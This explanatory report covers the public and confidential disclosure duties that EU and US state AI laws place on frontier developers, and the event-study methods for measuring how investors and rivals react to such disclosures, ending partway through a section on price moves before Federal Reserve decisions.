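# How Investors and Rival Companies Respond When AI Developers Must Publish Information About Their Work

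## What AI developers must publish, when, and who can read it

AI disclosure laws require companies that train AI models ("developers") to publish what data went into a model, how they look for dangerous capabilities, and what their tests found. Such laws are in force in the European Union and California, and will take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. Securities law separately requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about matters that affect the value of the business. Legislators wrote the AI laws mainly to protect the public and copyright holders, but investors and rival developers can also read what developers publish. Investors may decide that a company is worth more or less than its current share price implies. Rivals may learn how far ahead or behind they are and change their research plans.

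How strongly investors and rival companies react depends first on what the laws make public. Developers must report a lot of information that only regulators see.

### Required, scheduled and surprising

A *required disclosure* is one that a law or a regulator demands, and a *voluntary disclosure* is one that the company could have kept to itself. A voluntary disclosure can become a required one, as happened in California with frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' written procedures for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their most capable models. In the findings that open SB 53, the state's main AI safety law, the legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing these frameworks voluntarily. The findings are reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA, a public database of AI legislation. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required the largest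 developers to publish a framework. The change matters to readers because a company that publishes voluntarily can choose when to do so and can say nothing after a bad test result.

With a *scheduled disclosure*, such as Alphabet's quarterly results, everyone knows the date in advance but not the content. An *event-triggered disclosure* is due when something happens, such as a security breach or a model launch. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model before it deploys the model or at the same time. Most public disclosure duties in the AI laws are event-triggered, usually by a launch. Investors therefore tend to receive the report and the product on the same day, which makes it hard to tell which one moved the price.

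The last term is *surprise*, the difference between what a company releases and what investors expected. Very bad news can leave a share price almost unchanged if investors already expected it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer is about to publish the safety report on a new model, and that it would lose $10 billion in delayed sales if the report found dangerous cyber capability. If investors think that finding is 80 percent likely, they have already lowered the company's value by $8 billion. A report that confirms the danger lowers it by another $2 billion, while a report that finds no such danger raises it by $8 billion.

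### The duties as they stood in December 2026

The US state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU uses a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

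| Law | Who must comply | What becomes public | What goes to regulators only | Date or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Providers that place a model on the EU market | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request | August 2, 2025 for new models; August 2, 2027 for older ones |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers above 10²⁵ operations, or whose model the Commission designates | The Commission's list of such models | Notification; safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports under the Code of Practice | Notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold; model report by launch |
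| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI systems open to Californians and released since January 1, 2022 | Documentation of training data | Nothing | January 1, 2026, then before each new release or substantial modification |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | Framework (large only); transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months (large only); critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026; report at or before launch; framework changes within 30 days |
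| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a state list of large developers | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statements | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of an annual audit | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
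| US securities law | Companies whose shares trade on US exchanges | Prospectus, annual and interim reports, reports of specified events | Draft prospectuses, until the company files publicly | Reporting calendar; generally four business days after a specified event |

Europe's training summary follows a template from the European Commission. Among other things, a provider names the main datasets and lists the top 10 percent of web domains by volume of content scraped (smaller firms list fewer). It gives the amount of data only in broad bands. Under Article 52(6) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission must publish the list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it knows that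 the model will. That notification can come well before launch, when a rival would most like to know about it.

The Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, receives a safety framework from each signatory and a report on each model with systemic risk. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's legal duties still bind both companies.

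California's AB 2013 has no computing threshold, so it covers far more companies than the newer SB 53. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data, according to CalMatters' bill record. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the first deadline for this documentation as January 1, 2026. SB 53 took effect the same day, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

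The SB 53 transparency report contains less than its name suggests. Every frontier developer must give its web address, a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. An ordinary launch announcement would include nearly all of that. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. These additions are the part most likely to surprise an investor. The report does not have to include the amount of computing power, the cost of the training run, the model's architecture or the training method, which a rival's research staff would look for first.

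New York's statute copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the dangers of internal use, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York also requires every large developer to file a disclosure statement every two years, in which a privately held company must name each owner of 5 percent or more. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statute keeps contact details off that list but does not mention ownership, so it is unclear whether the public will learn who holds large stakes in a private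 developer.

Illinois went furthest when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviation and assess internal controls. Of the disclosures required by AI laws, these reports are the most like audited company accounts. They are also the closest to scheduled disclosures, since investors will know roughly when each one is due. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety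 Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for both frameworks and audits. The statute does not delay launch reports in the same way, so they appear to begin in 2027, a year before Illinois requires the frameworks that the reports' risk summaries draw on.

The penalties differ by orders of magnitude. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and neither state lets private parties sue under its act. In Europe, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $3 million is less than an hour's revenue, while 3 percent of a full year's revenue is almost $1 billion. An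 investor therefore has some reason to care about a European finding of non-compliance for the fine alone, whereas a state penalty would matter only for what it revealed about the company.

### What stays with the regulator

Most of what a developer learns while building and testing a model does not become public. The EU's technical documentation covers the design of the training process, the computing power and the energy use, and a provider gives it to the AI Office on request, under a duty of confidentiality. A company that uses a new model internally for months before release must assess the catastrophic risk of that use. In California, it sends a summary of the assessment to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state's public-records law does not cover those summaries, incident reports, or reports that employees make under the whistleblower rules. New York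 and Illinois also exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from their public-records laws. In Illinois, even the state's own copy of the audit report is redacted by default.

Information that nobody outside the agency has read cannot change what investors will pay, but it can still become public. State officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government, including the federal government, and each transfer adds people who could leak them. Some of the information will also appear in official summaries. California's emergency office must give the legislature its first report on critical safety incidents on January 1, 2027, and another every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. All of these reports will combine incidents and leave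 out names. Investors therefore can't tell from them which company's shares to sell, although so few developers exceed 10²⁶ operations that some readers will guess. New York's new AI office can also consider further publication rules, including for information that follows a critical incident, so what the state makes public may change.

Developers don't have to report every event that matters to investors, even confidentially. In all three states, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. A thief could therefore sell stolen weights to a competitor and destroy much of a company's value without triggering the reporting duty. The New York and Illinois acts explicitly exclude losses in equity value from damage to property, so a collapse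 in a share price cannot count toward the $1 billion of damage that helps to define a catastrophe.

Securities law fills part of that gap for listed companies. Its test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important, and it has no list of AI topics. A company that concluded that a theft of model weights had damaged its business might well have to tell shareholders within days, even if state AI laws did not require it to publish anything about the theft. A listed developer may also have to tell shareholders about an incident that it reports confidentially to California. A private developer has only the duty to report to the state.

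### Whether federal law has displaced the state duties

As of December 2, 2026, states were still acting without comprehensive federal AI legislation, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The Trump administration has tried for a year to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state rules it considers too burdensome, proposing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which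 federal regulation would override some state AI laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the three is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. But pressure can still lead a state to change its own law. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter, notice-based law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled.

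Congress, unlike the executive branch, could override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the current proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would cover developers above 10²⁶ operations and would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would instead override only state laws less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte and that her version would add disclosure and audit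 duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which favors her approach to state laws.

Each state law already lets a state agency designate an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. A developer that follows the federal standard would then count as compliant with the state one, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

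### Which developers have a share price

Researchers can observe how investors respond only where shares trade, and companies that mainly build AI models began listing their shares recently. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both had revenue far below $500 million at the time, so even with a model above the computing threshold they would have faced only the lighter state duties, which do not include risk summaries.

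SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI, has been publicly traded since June 2026. Its share price also reflects its rocket and satellite internet businesses, so a disclosure about Grok would have to be very significant to have a visible effect on the price. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta present the same difficulty because most of their value comes from advertising, although their long price histories help.

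Anthropic is the newest and clearest case because it is a large frontier developer subject to both SB 53 and securities law, with little business besides AI. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised about $81 billion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offering passed SpaceX's as the largest on record (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). By the close on December 2, the shares had nine trading days of prices.

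OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. Like Anthropic, it must publish a framework and launch reports under the AI laws, but it does not have to publish quarterly results, and it has no daily share price that could show how investors react. Investors own stakes in it indirectly, mainly through Microsoft. They can also trade its competitors, so a safety report from OpenAI could move Anthropic's shares before OpenAI lists its own.

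## How an event study measures the effect of an announcement

An event study estimates how much an announcement changed a company's value. A researcher takes the change in the share price when the news came out and subtracts the change that would have happened without the news. Nobody can observe that second change, so the researcher estimates it from how the share price moved on other days.

According to MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), the first published event study may be James Dolley's 1933 study of 95 stock splits, in which he counted 57 price rises and 26 falls. A company splits its stock by giving shareholders extra shares in proportion to what they own, so 1,000 shares worth $50 each might become 2,000 worth $25 each. A count like Dolley's can't separate the effect of a split from a rise in the whole market.

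Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll made that separation in 1969. They collected 940 splits of 622 shares on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959, according to *FFJR*, a textbook chapter that repeats their calculations on newer data. Companies often raised their dividends soon after a split, so investors could take a split as a sign that directors were confident about profits. They examined how quickly share prices adjusted to that sign and found, on average, no further drift after the split took effect. Kothari and Warner observe in *Econometrics of Event Studies* (2006) that the basic format of event studies has not changed since.

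### Working through one announcement

The researcher first has to find the day investors learned the news. For a stock split, that is the day the company announces it, which comes before the day the new shares arrive. In a random sample of 52 splits from the 1969 study, the median gap between the two dates was 44.5 days. The study used monthly prices and counted from the later date, so the typical announcement came more than a month before the study's "event". For a safety framework under California's SB 53, the right date is the day the developer posted it, which may be well before the legal deadline. Companies often publish after the stock market closes, so researchers usually include the next trading day too.

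Next comes a prediction of what the share would have done with no news. The most common tool is the *market model*, a straight line that the researcher fits to the share's past returns (a return is the percentage change in price, including any dividend):

expected return = α + β × market return

Beta (β) is the share's sensitivity to the market, and alpha (α) is its average return when the market is flat. A broad index such as the S&P 500 usually stands in for the market. MacKinlay suggests that the line could be fitted to the 120 trading days before the event, and he uses 250 days in his own example. Researchers normally leave the days around the event out of the fit because the news would distort the prediction. The 1969 study left out the fifteen months before every split for a similar reason.

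Suppose a share has a beta of 1.4 and an alpha of 0, and it falls 4.4 percent on a day when the market falls 1.0 percent. The market model predicts a fall of 1.4 percent. The remaining −3.0 percent is the *abnormal return*.

To judge whether −3.0 percent is a large abnormal return, researchers compare it with how much the share moves on days without news. In this example, the standard deviation of the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days, called the residual volatility, is 2.5 percent. Dividing −3.0 by 2.5 gives a t-value of −1.2. Researchers usually want a t-value above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance alone produces only 5 percent of the time. If abnormal returns follow a normal distribution, this share's return differs from its predicted return by 3 percentage points or more on about 23 percent of ordinary days, or roughly once a week, so a single event like this is weak evidence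 that an announcement had an effect.

The researcher can also add up the abnormal returns over several days to get the *cumulative abnormal return*, which captures the effect of news that reaches investors gradually. Random movements also add up, and their standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days. Suppose the share's return is another 0.5 percentage points below the prediction the next day. The cumulative abnormal return is now −3.5 percent, but its standard deviation is also 3.5 percent, so the t-value shrinks to −1.0, which is weaker evidence of an effect even though the measured loss is larger.

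### The smallest effect a study can find

Averaging over many announcements makes a real effect easier to detect because random movements tend to cancel out. If the abnormal return for a single event has a standard deviation of 2.5 percent, the average over 25 independent events has a standard error of 2.5 percent divided by the square root of 25, or 0.5 percent.

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means 80 percent of the time, in a test at the 5 percent level:

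minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × σ × √(L ÷ N)

Here σ is the residual volatility per day, L is the number of days in the window and N is the number of independent events. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80 percent of estimates to be significant. For 25 one-day events, the formula gives 1.4 percent. For 30 events, each with a standard deviation of 4 percent, it gives 2.0 percent. This agrees with MacKinlay's tables, which show that such a study would detect a 2.0 percent effect 78 percent of the time.

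With residual volatility of 2.5 percent a day, the minimum detectable effect depends on the window and the number of events as follows:

| Window | 1 event | 25 events | 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.0% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 days | 9.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 days | 15.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 21 days (about a month) | 32.1% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

An effect is harder to detect when it is spread over a long window. Kothari and Warner calculated that a study of six typical shares can detect a 10 percent abnormal return if all of it falls on one known day. If the return is spread over six months, a study of 200 shares would detect it only 65 percent of the time. The choice of company matters nearly as much, because effects are harder to detect in volatile shares. Between 1990 and 2002, the average US-listed share had a daily standard deviation of 5.3 percent. The average was 1.4 percent for the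 least volatile tenth of shares and 11.8 percent for the most volatile tenth. Large companies' shares tend to be less volatile, so the same percentage effect is easier to detect in Alphabet than in a small developer. However, a disclosure about one AI model concerns a smaller part of Alphabet's value.

### Measuring the surprise

The price change on the day of an announcement reflects only the surprise, which can be much smaller than the news. In the earlier example of a safety report that might reveal a $10 billion problem, the developer lost $2 billion if the report confirmed the danger and gained $8 billion if it did not. For a developer worth about $500 billion (another invented number), that is a fall of 0.4 percent or a rise of 1.6 percent. At the volatility in the worked example, a researcher would need about 300 reports that confirmed the danger to detect the fall, and about 20 that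 did not to detect the rise.

Company earnings are the easiest case, because analysts publish forecasts. MacKinlay studied 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. He took the average analyst forecast from the last month of the quarter as the market's expectation. Earnings more than 2.5 percent above the forecast counted as good news, more than 2.5 percent below as bad news, and anything between as no news. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was +0.97 percent for the 189 good-news announcements and −0.68 percent for the 238 bad-news announcements. Both are many standard errors from zero. For the 173 no-news announcements it was −0.09 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

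That result depends on the forecasts. Without them, a researcher would have had to average all 600 announcements together. The weighted average of MacKinlay's three figures is about 0.01 percent, so the researcher would have concluded that earnings announcements don't move share prices.

Safety reports seem to have no equivalent of the analysts' forecast. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) used a substitute in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of bond yields around the release of new AI models. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when general AI will arrive, and Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the median predicted date moved earlier or later in the weeks around each release. They counted a move to an earlier date as good news about the pace of progress. The substitute is imperfect because Metaculus is not a betting market and its forecasts may change more slowly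 than prices.

A researcher who doesn't predict whether an announcement will raise or lower the share price can test whether the price moved more than usual in either direction, or whether investors traded more shares than usual. Kothari and Warner cite studies of this kind going back to 1968. Such a test can show that investors learned something from the announcement, but not whether they thought it was good news.

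### What a zero result can mean

If the price does not move, investors may have expected the news, thought it irrelevant to the company's value, or not read it. Even professional investors may not read everything. As Fama acknowledged in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991), the idea that prices fully reflect all available information holds in its strong form only if gathering information and trading on it cost nothing. A long safety framework takes an analyst time to read, and that time is well spent only if the document contains something that changes the valuation.

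Price movements on other dates can help distinguish these explanations. If investors expected the news, the price should have moved earlier, when they formed the expectation. If nobody read the document, the price should move later, when a newspaper or an analyst reports the same facts. If investors read it and thought it irrelevant, the price should not move at either time.

A researcher first has to check that the study could have found an effect. The single event in the worked example has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −7.9 to +1.9 percent, so the true effect could be a large loss or a modest gain. The interval for MacKinlay's no-news group is about −0.3 to +0.1 percent. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the second rules out an effect that an investor would care about. An average can also be zero because good and bad news cancel out, as they nearly did across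 his 600 announcements.

### Where the method goes wrong

Companies may release unrelated news during the event window. Averaging across many events removes most of its effect, because unrelated news is about as likely to raise one company's share price as to lower another's. But averaging can't remove the effect of news that comes out with every disclosure. SB 53's transparency reports tend to come out with the models they describe, so a study of a hundred launches would give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of the report and the model release.

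In MacKinlay's sample, companies with good news had gained 2.2 percentage points more than predicted by the day after the announcement. Nearly half of that gain, 1.0 points, came in the twenty trading days before it. MacKinlay concludes that investors gradually learn what is coming. Part of the early gain may also reflect outdated forecasts, since news that arrived after the last month of the quarter counted as a surprise even if investors had known it for days.

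Because AI developers often give outsiders early access to a model, Andrews and Farboodi begin their windows up to 30 trading days before each launch. METR, which evaluates AI systems, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. A longer window captures more of the price movement caused by leaks, but also more unrelated movement. Prices can drift before an announcement for other reasons too. Shares of companies joining the S&P 500 index tend to rise more than predicted before the announcement, and researchers have often attributed this to traders anticipating the news. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, found that the gap disappears when the prediction better accounts for the kind of companies that join.

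Laws are particularly hard to study this way because politicians debate them in public for months. Share prices adjust a little each time passage becomes more likely, so there may be no effect left to measure on the day the law is signed. MacKinlay describes a study of merger regulation in which the researchers looked for the dates when the odds changed. They still found mostly insignificant effects, and he could not rule out that the lack of clear dates was the reason.

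AI companies' shares tend to rise and fall together for reasons the market model misses, so a study of how 25 of them responded on the day SB 53 took effect does not have 25 independent observations. If the abnormal returns of any two companies have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 1.8 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and the minimum detectable effect is 5.0 percent instead of 1.4 percent. Adding companies barely helps, because the standard error cannot fall below 1.77 percent at that correlation.

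Kothari and Warner describe a common remedy. The researcher combines the companies into one portfolio and compares its return on the event day with its returns on, say, 180 other days. The portfolio's ordinary ups and downs already reflect the companies' tendency to move together. But big news often makes prices more volatile in general, so the ordinary days understate the noise on the event day, and the test detects effects that aren't there.

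Event windows can overlap when announcements come close together. Andrews and Farboodi had 30 release dates in 38 months, 16 of them in 2025, and used windows of 30 trading days on either side. A single day could therefore be the tenth day after one launch and the fifth day before another. They used a regression (a statistical method that estimates several influences at once) with a separate term for each number of days before or after a launch, so a day that falls in two windows gets both terms. This works fully only if investors respond to every launch in the same way. They accept that flaw because they think ignoring the overlap would be worse.

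The market model needs a price history to predict a stock's normal return, and Anthropic's is still too short to use. For newly listed companies, researchers often assume an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1, which means subtracting the market's return from the stock's. In the worked example, this gives an abnormal return of −3.4 percent instead of −3.0, a harmless error. On a day when the market falls 6 percent, the same wrong beta adds an error of 2.4 percentage points, almost as large as the residual volatility.

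Kothari and Warner treat such errors as minor in short windows, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu show when that is safe. If the events fall on many random dates, the market's rises and falls average out and the choice of model hardly matters. It can matter when there is only one date and the market is turbulent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a well-known finding that companies with political connections gained when the new Treasury Secretary was announced in 2008. The market moved by more than 6 percent on several of the days studied. The effect disappeared when they replaced the market model with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other shares that had closely tracked the connected companies beforehand. The mix must leave out shares that the news also affects, which is a problem when the obvious candidates are rivals, since the news may affect them too.

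### Tests for small samples

The t-value assumes that abnormal returns follow a normal distribution, but shares have more extreme days than that. The difference usually matters little in a study of hundreds of events, but it does matter in a study of one company and one event. In *Valid Inference in Single Firm, Single Event Studies*, Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013) found that the standard test performed poorly on US data from 2000 to 2007, both raising false alarms and missing real effects. Their alternative, which does not assume a normal distribution, ranks the abnormal returns from before the event and checks where the event day's return falls among them. With 250 earlier days, a fall would have to be among the worst dozen or so to be significant at the 5 percent level.

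A *permutation test* extends this idea to windows of several days. Nguyen and Wolf (2023), in *Single-firm inference in event studies via the permutation test*, set it out for one company:

1. Calculate the abnormal return for every day in the estimation period and in the event window.
2. Divide the cumulative abnormal return over the event window by its standard error, as in an ordinary t-test.
3. Shuffle all the days at random, so that ordinary days land in the event window, and calculate the same figure again.
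4. Repeat at least 10,000 times. The share of shuffles that give a result as extreme as the real one is the p-value, the probability of getting such a result by chance.

The permutation test gets its distribution from the shuffled data, whereas the t-test has to assume one. Nguyen and Wolf calculate that for a share with very frequent extreme days, a t-test meant to give a false positive 1 percent of the time gives one 2.1 percent of the time. The permutation test avoids this error but requires every day's data to come from the same distribution. Elsas and Schoch warn in *Robust inference in single firm/single event analyses* that estimates for one company are biased when volatility differs between the earlier period and the event, which could easily happen if a safety report came out during a sell-off.

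Researchers with several events can shuffle the dates instead of the returns. Andrews and Farboodi draw random trading days within each calendar year, as many as there were real releases that year, and run the analysis on these fake dates. They repeat this 5,000 times to see how large an effect chance produces, including the influence of other news in those years. If the real result is at the 95th percentile of the fake ones, the two-sided p-value is about 10 percent, because an equally extreme result in the other direction would also count. The test assumes that the real dates are as good as random within each year, which may be false if one developer rushes out a model because a rival has just released one.

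The *time-shift test* drops that assumption. The researcher keeps the release dates fixed, including any clusters, and slides the whole price series forward or backward against them. Andrews and Farboodi slide theirs by up to 199 trading days in each direction and recalculate the effect at every step. If releases moved prices, the effect at the true alignment should stand out from the effects at the shifted ones. Because neighboring shifts give nearly the same results, Andrews and Farboodi count the extreme results among all 399 positions but divide by only 200, which raises the p-value and makes the test harder to pass. The test still assumes that price changes behave in much the same way throughout the period.

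The test also needs a lot of data. The study had to exclude every release after July 7, 2025, because there were not yet enough later prices. A study of Anthropic's shares would need 199 trading days on each side of an event, which the company will not have until the middle of 2028. A researcher could start sooner by using fewer shifts, but the smallest p-value the test can give is 2 / (N + 1), where N is the number of shifts in each direction. That is 1 percent with 199 shifts and 5 percent with 39, so with 39 even the strongest possible result would only just reach the usual threshold.

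## How prices move around scheduled official releases in other fields

Governments publish inflation and jobs figures, interest-rate decisions, bank stress-test results and companies' toxic emissions on a regular schedule. Researchers have studied hundreds of these releases. In the best cases they know both the forecast and the minute of publication, so their evidence is much stronger than any available for AI disclosures. Prices jump when a figure differs from the forecast, usually within minutes, and barely move when a release repeats known information. If AI disclosures follow the same pattern, a safety framework should have little effect on a share price, and a summary of training data could have slightly more.

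### Economic data

In *How Markets Process Information* (1993), Ederington and Lee studied interest rate and currency futures from 1988 to 1991. Futures are contracts to buy or sell at an agreed price on a later date. They found that scheduled economic releases accounted for most of how volatility varied by hour and weekday. Most of the price change came within a minute of a major release. Prices then stayed much more volatile than normal for about 15 minutes, and slightly more volatile for several hours. These later movements were basically unrelated to the first one, so a trader who saw the initial jump could not profit by betting that it would continue.

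Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues (2002), in *Micro Effects of Macro Announcements*, measured the surprise itself. They recorded the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, the pound, the yen, the Swiss franc and the euro every five minutes from 1992 to 1998. For the market's expectation, they took the median forecast from a weekly telephone survey of about forty money managers. Because jobs and inflation come in different units, they put every surprise on the same scale:

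standardized surprise = (announced figure − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation of that indicator's surprises

A standardized surprise of 1 is therefore typical for any indicator. A surprise of that size in US payrolls, the monthly count of jobs outside farming, moved the dollar by 0.16 percent against the mark. Only 0.7 percent of all five-minute changes were larger than 0.10 percent. The part of an announcement that forecasters had predicted generally had no effect. In the five minutes after a release, the surprise alone often explained about 30 percent of the variation in the exchange rate, and sometimes nearly 60 percent.

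Such small effects are detectable only because the window is so short. For a share with a residual volatility of 2.5 percent a day, the minimum detectable effect of a single one-day event was 7.0 percent. If that volatility were spread evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours, a five-minute return would have a standard deviation of 0.28 percent, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.8 percent. So a researcher who knew the minute at which Anthropic posted a document could in principle detect an effect about nine times smaller than one who knew only the day, provided investors reacted within five minutes. Investors can read a payroll figure in a second. A trading firm could have a language model summarize a safety framework almost as quickly, but someone would still have to judge what the summary meant for the share price.

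Few German releases moved the mark. Investors knew the day of a German release but not the hour, while US agencies published at a fixed time. Andersen and colleagues suggest either that fewer traders were ready when the German figures came out, so prices adjusted over several hours, or that the figures leaked beforehand. AI developers also post documents without announcing the hour.

Andersen and colleagues sorted US economic indicators into groups, such as consumption and investment, and found that the earliest release in a group usually had the most effect. Orders for durable goods (long-lasting products such as machinery) moved the dollar against every currency they studied, but factory orders, which come out later and overlap with durable goods, did not.

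Bad news about the economy also moved exchange rates more than good news did. The sample comes entirely from a US expansion, when theory predicts that bad news will have unusually large effects, so the difference may not hold in a recession.

Bonds react most strongly to economic news, followed by currencies and then shares, according to Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues in *Real-Time Price Discovery in Stock, Bond and Foreign Exchange Markets*. The average reaction in shares is weak partly because the same news can mean opposite things at different times. In a study by Boyd, Hu and Jagannathan (2005), share prices rose on news of higher unemployment during expansions and fell on it during recessions, so an average over both periods hides much of the reaction. Disclosures about AI may have the same problem, since a report that a model has dangerous capabilities is also evidence that the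 model is capable.

### Higher returns on announcement days

Investors who hold shares through an announcement take a risk, because the news could be bad. If they demand a higher return for that risk, share prices should rise on average on announcement days, even when good and bad surprises balance out.

Savor and Wilson (2012), in *How Much Do Investors Care About Macroeconomic Risk?*, studied the US stock market from 1958 to 2009. They compared days when the government or the Federal Reserve was due to release inflation figures, employment figures or an interest-rate decision with all other days. Shares beat safe Treasury bills by an average of 11.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on announcement days and 1.1 on other days. The roughly 33 announcement days a year, 13 percent of trading days, contributed about 3.7 percentage points to the annual return of shares over Treasury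 bills, against about 2.4 from the other 219 days. Scheduled announcement days therefore accounted for more than 60 percent of that extra return.

Savor and Wilson got the same result after controlling for surprises in the announcements, which suggests that the higher returns did not arise simply because the US economy did better than expected in those decades. They also found higher returns in nine of ten five-year periods, including some when the economy did poorly. However, share prices were only 4 percent more volatile on announcement days, which looks like too little extra risk to justify returns ten times as high. They suggest that investors fear learning that the whole economy is in trouble, a risk that ordinary volatility does not capture.

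The pattern held when Ai, Bansal and Guo (2023), in *Macroeconomic Announcement Premium*, extended the data to 2023 with a slightly different list of releases. They found 10.68 basis points on announcement days and 0.93 on other days.

Savor and Wilson also looked at 15 days between 2001 and 2009 on which the Federal Reserve made unscheduled announcements. Shares fell by an average of 89.2 basis points on those days. A central bank usually acts between meetings because something has gone wrong, so the timing alone is bad news. Similarly, if an AI developer updates its framework between model launches, investors may guess that an incident has occurred before they read the new text.

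An average rise in share prices on the publication day of scheduled disclosures, such as the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028, would not prove that the disclosures contained good news. The rise could instead compensate investors for the risk of a bad report. It is less clear that investors in a single company would demand such compensation, because they can spread the risk by owning other shares. However, Savor and Wilson cite several studies in which companies' shares also earn unusually high returns around earnings announcements.

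### The rise before Federal Reserve decisions

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, holds eight scheduled meetings a year. Lucca and Moench (2012), in *The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift*, measured the return on the S&P 500 index over the 24 hours ending about 15 minutes before each decision was released. Between September 1994 and March 2011, the index rose by an average of 49 basis points ahead of 131 meetings. It rose before 98 of them and fell before 33. The average return for the rest of the afternoon after the announcement was about zero.

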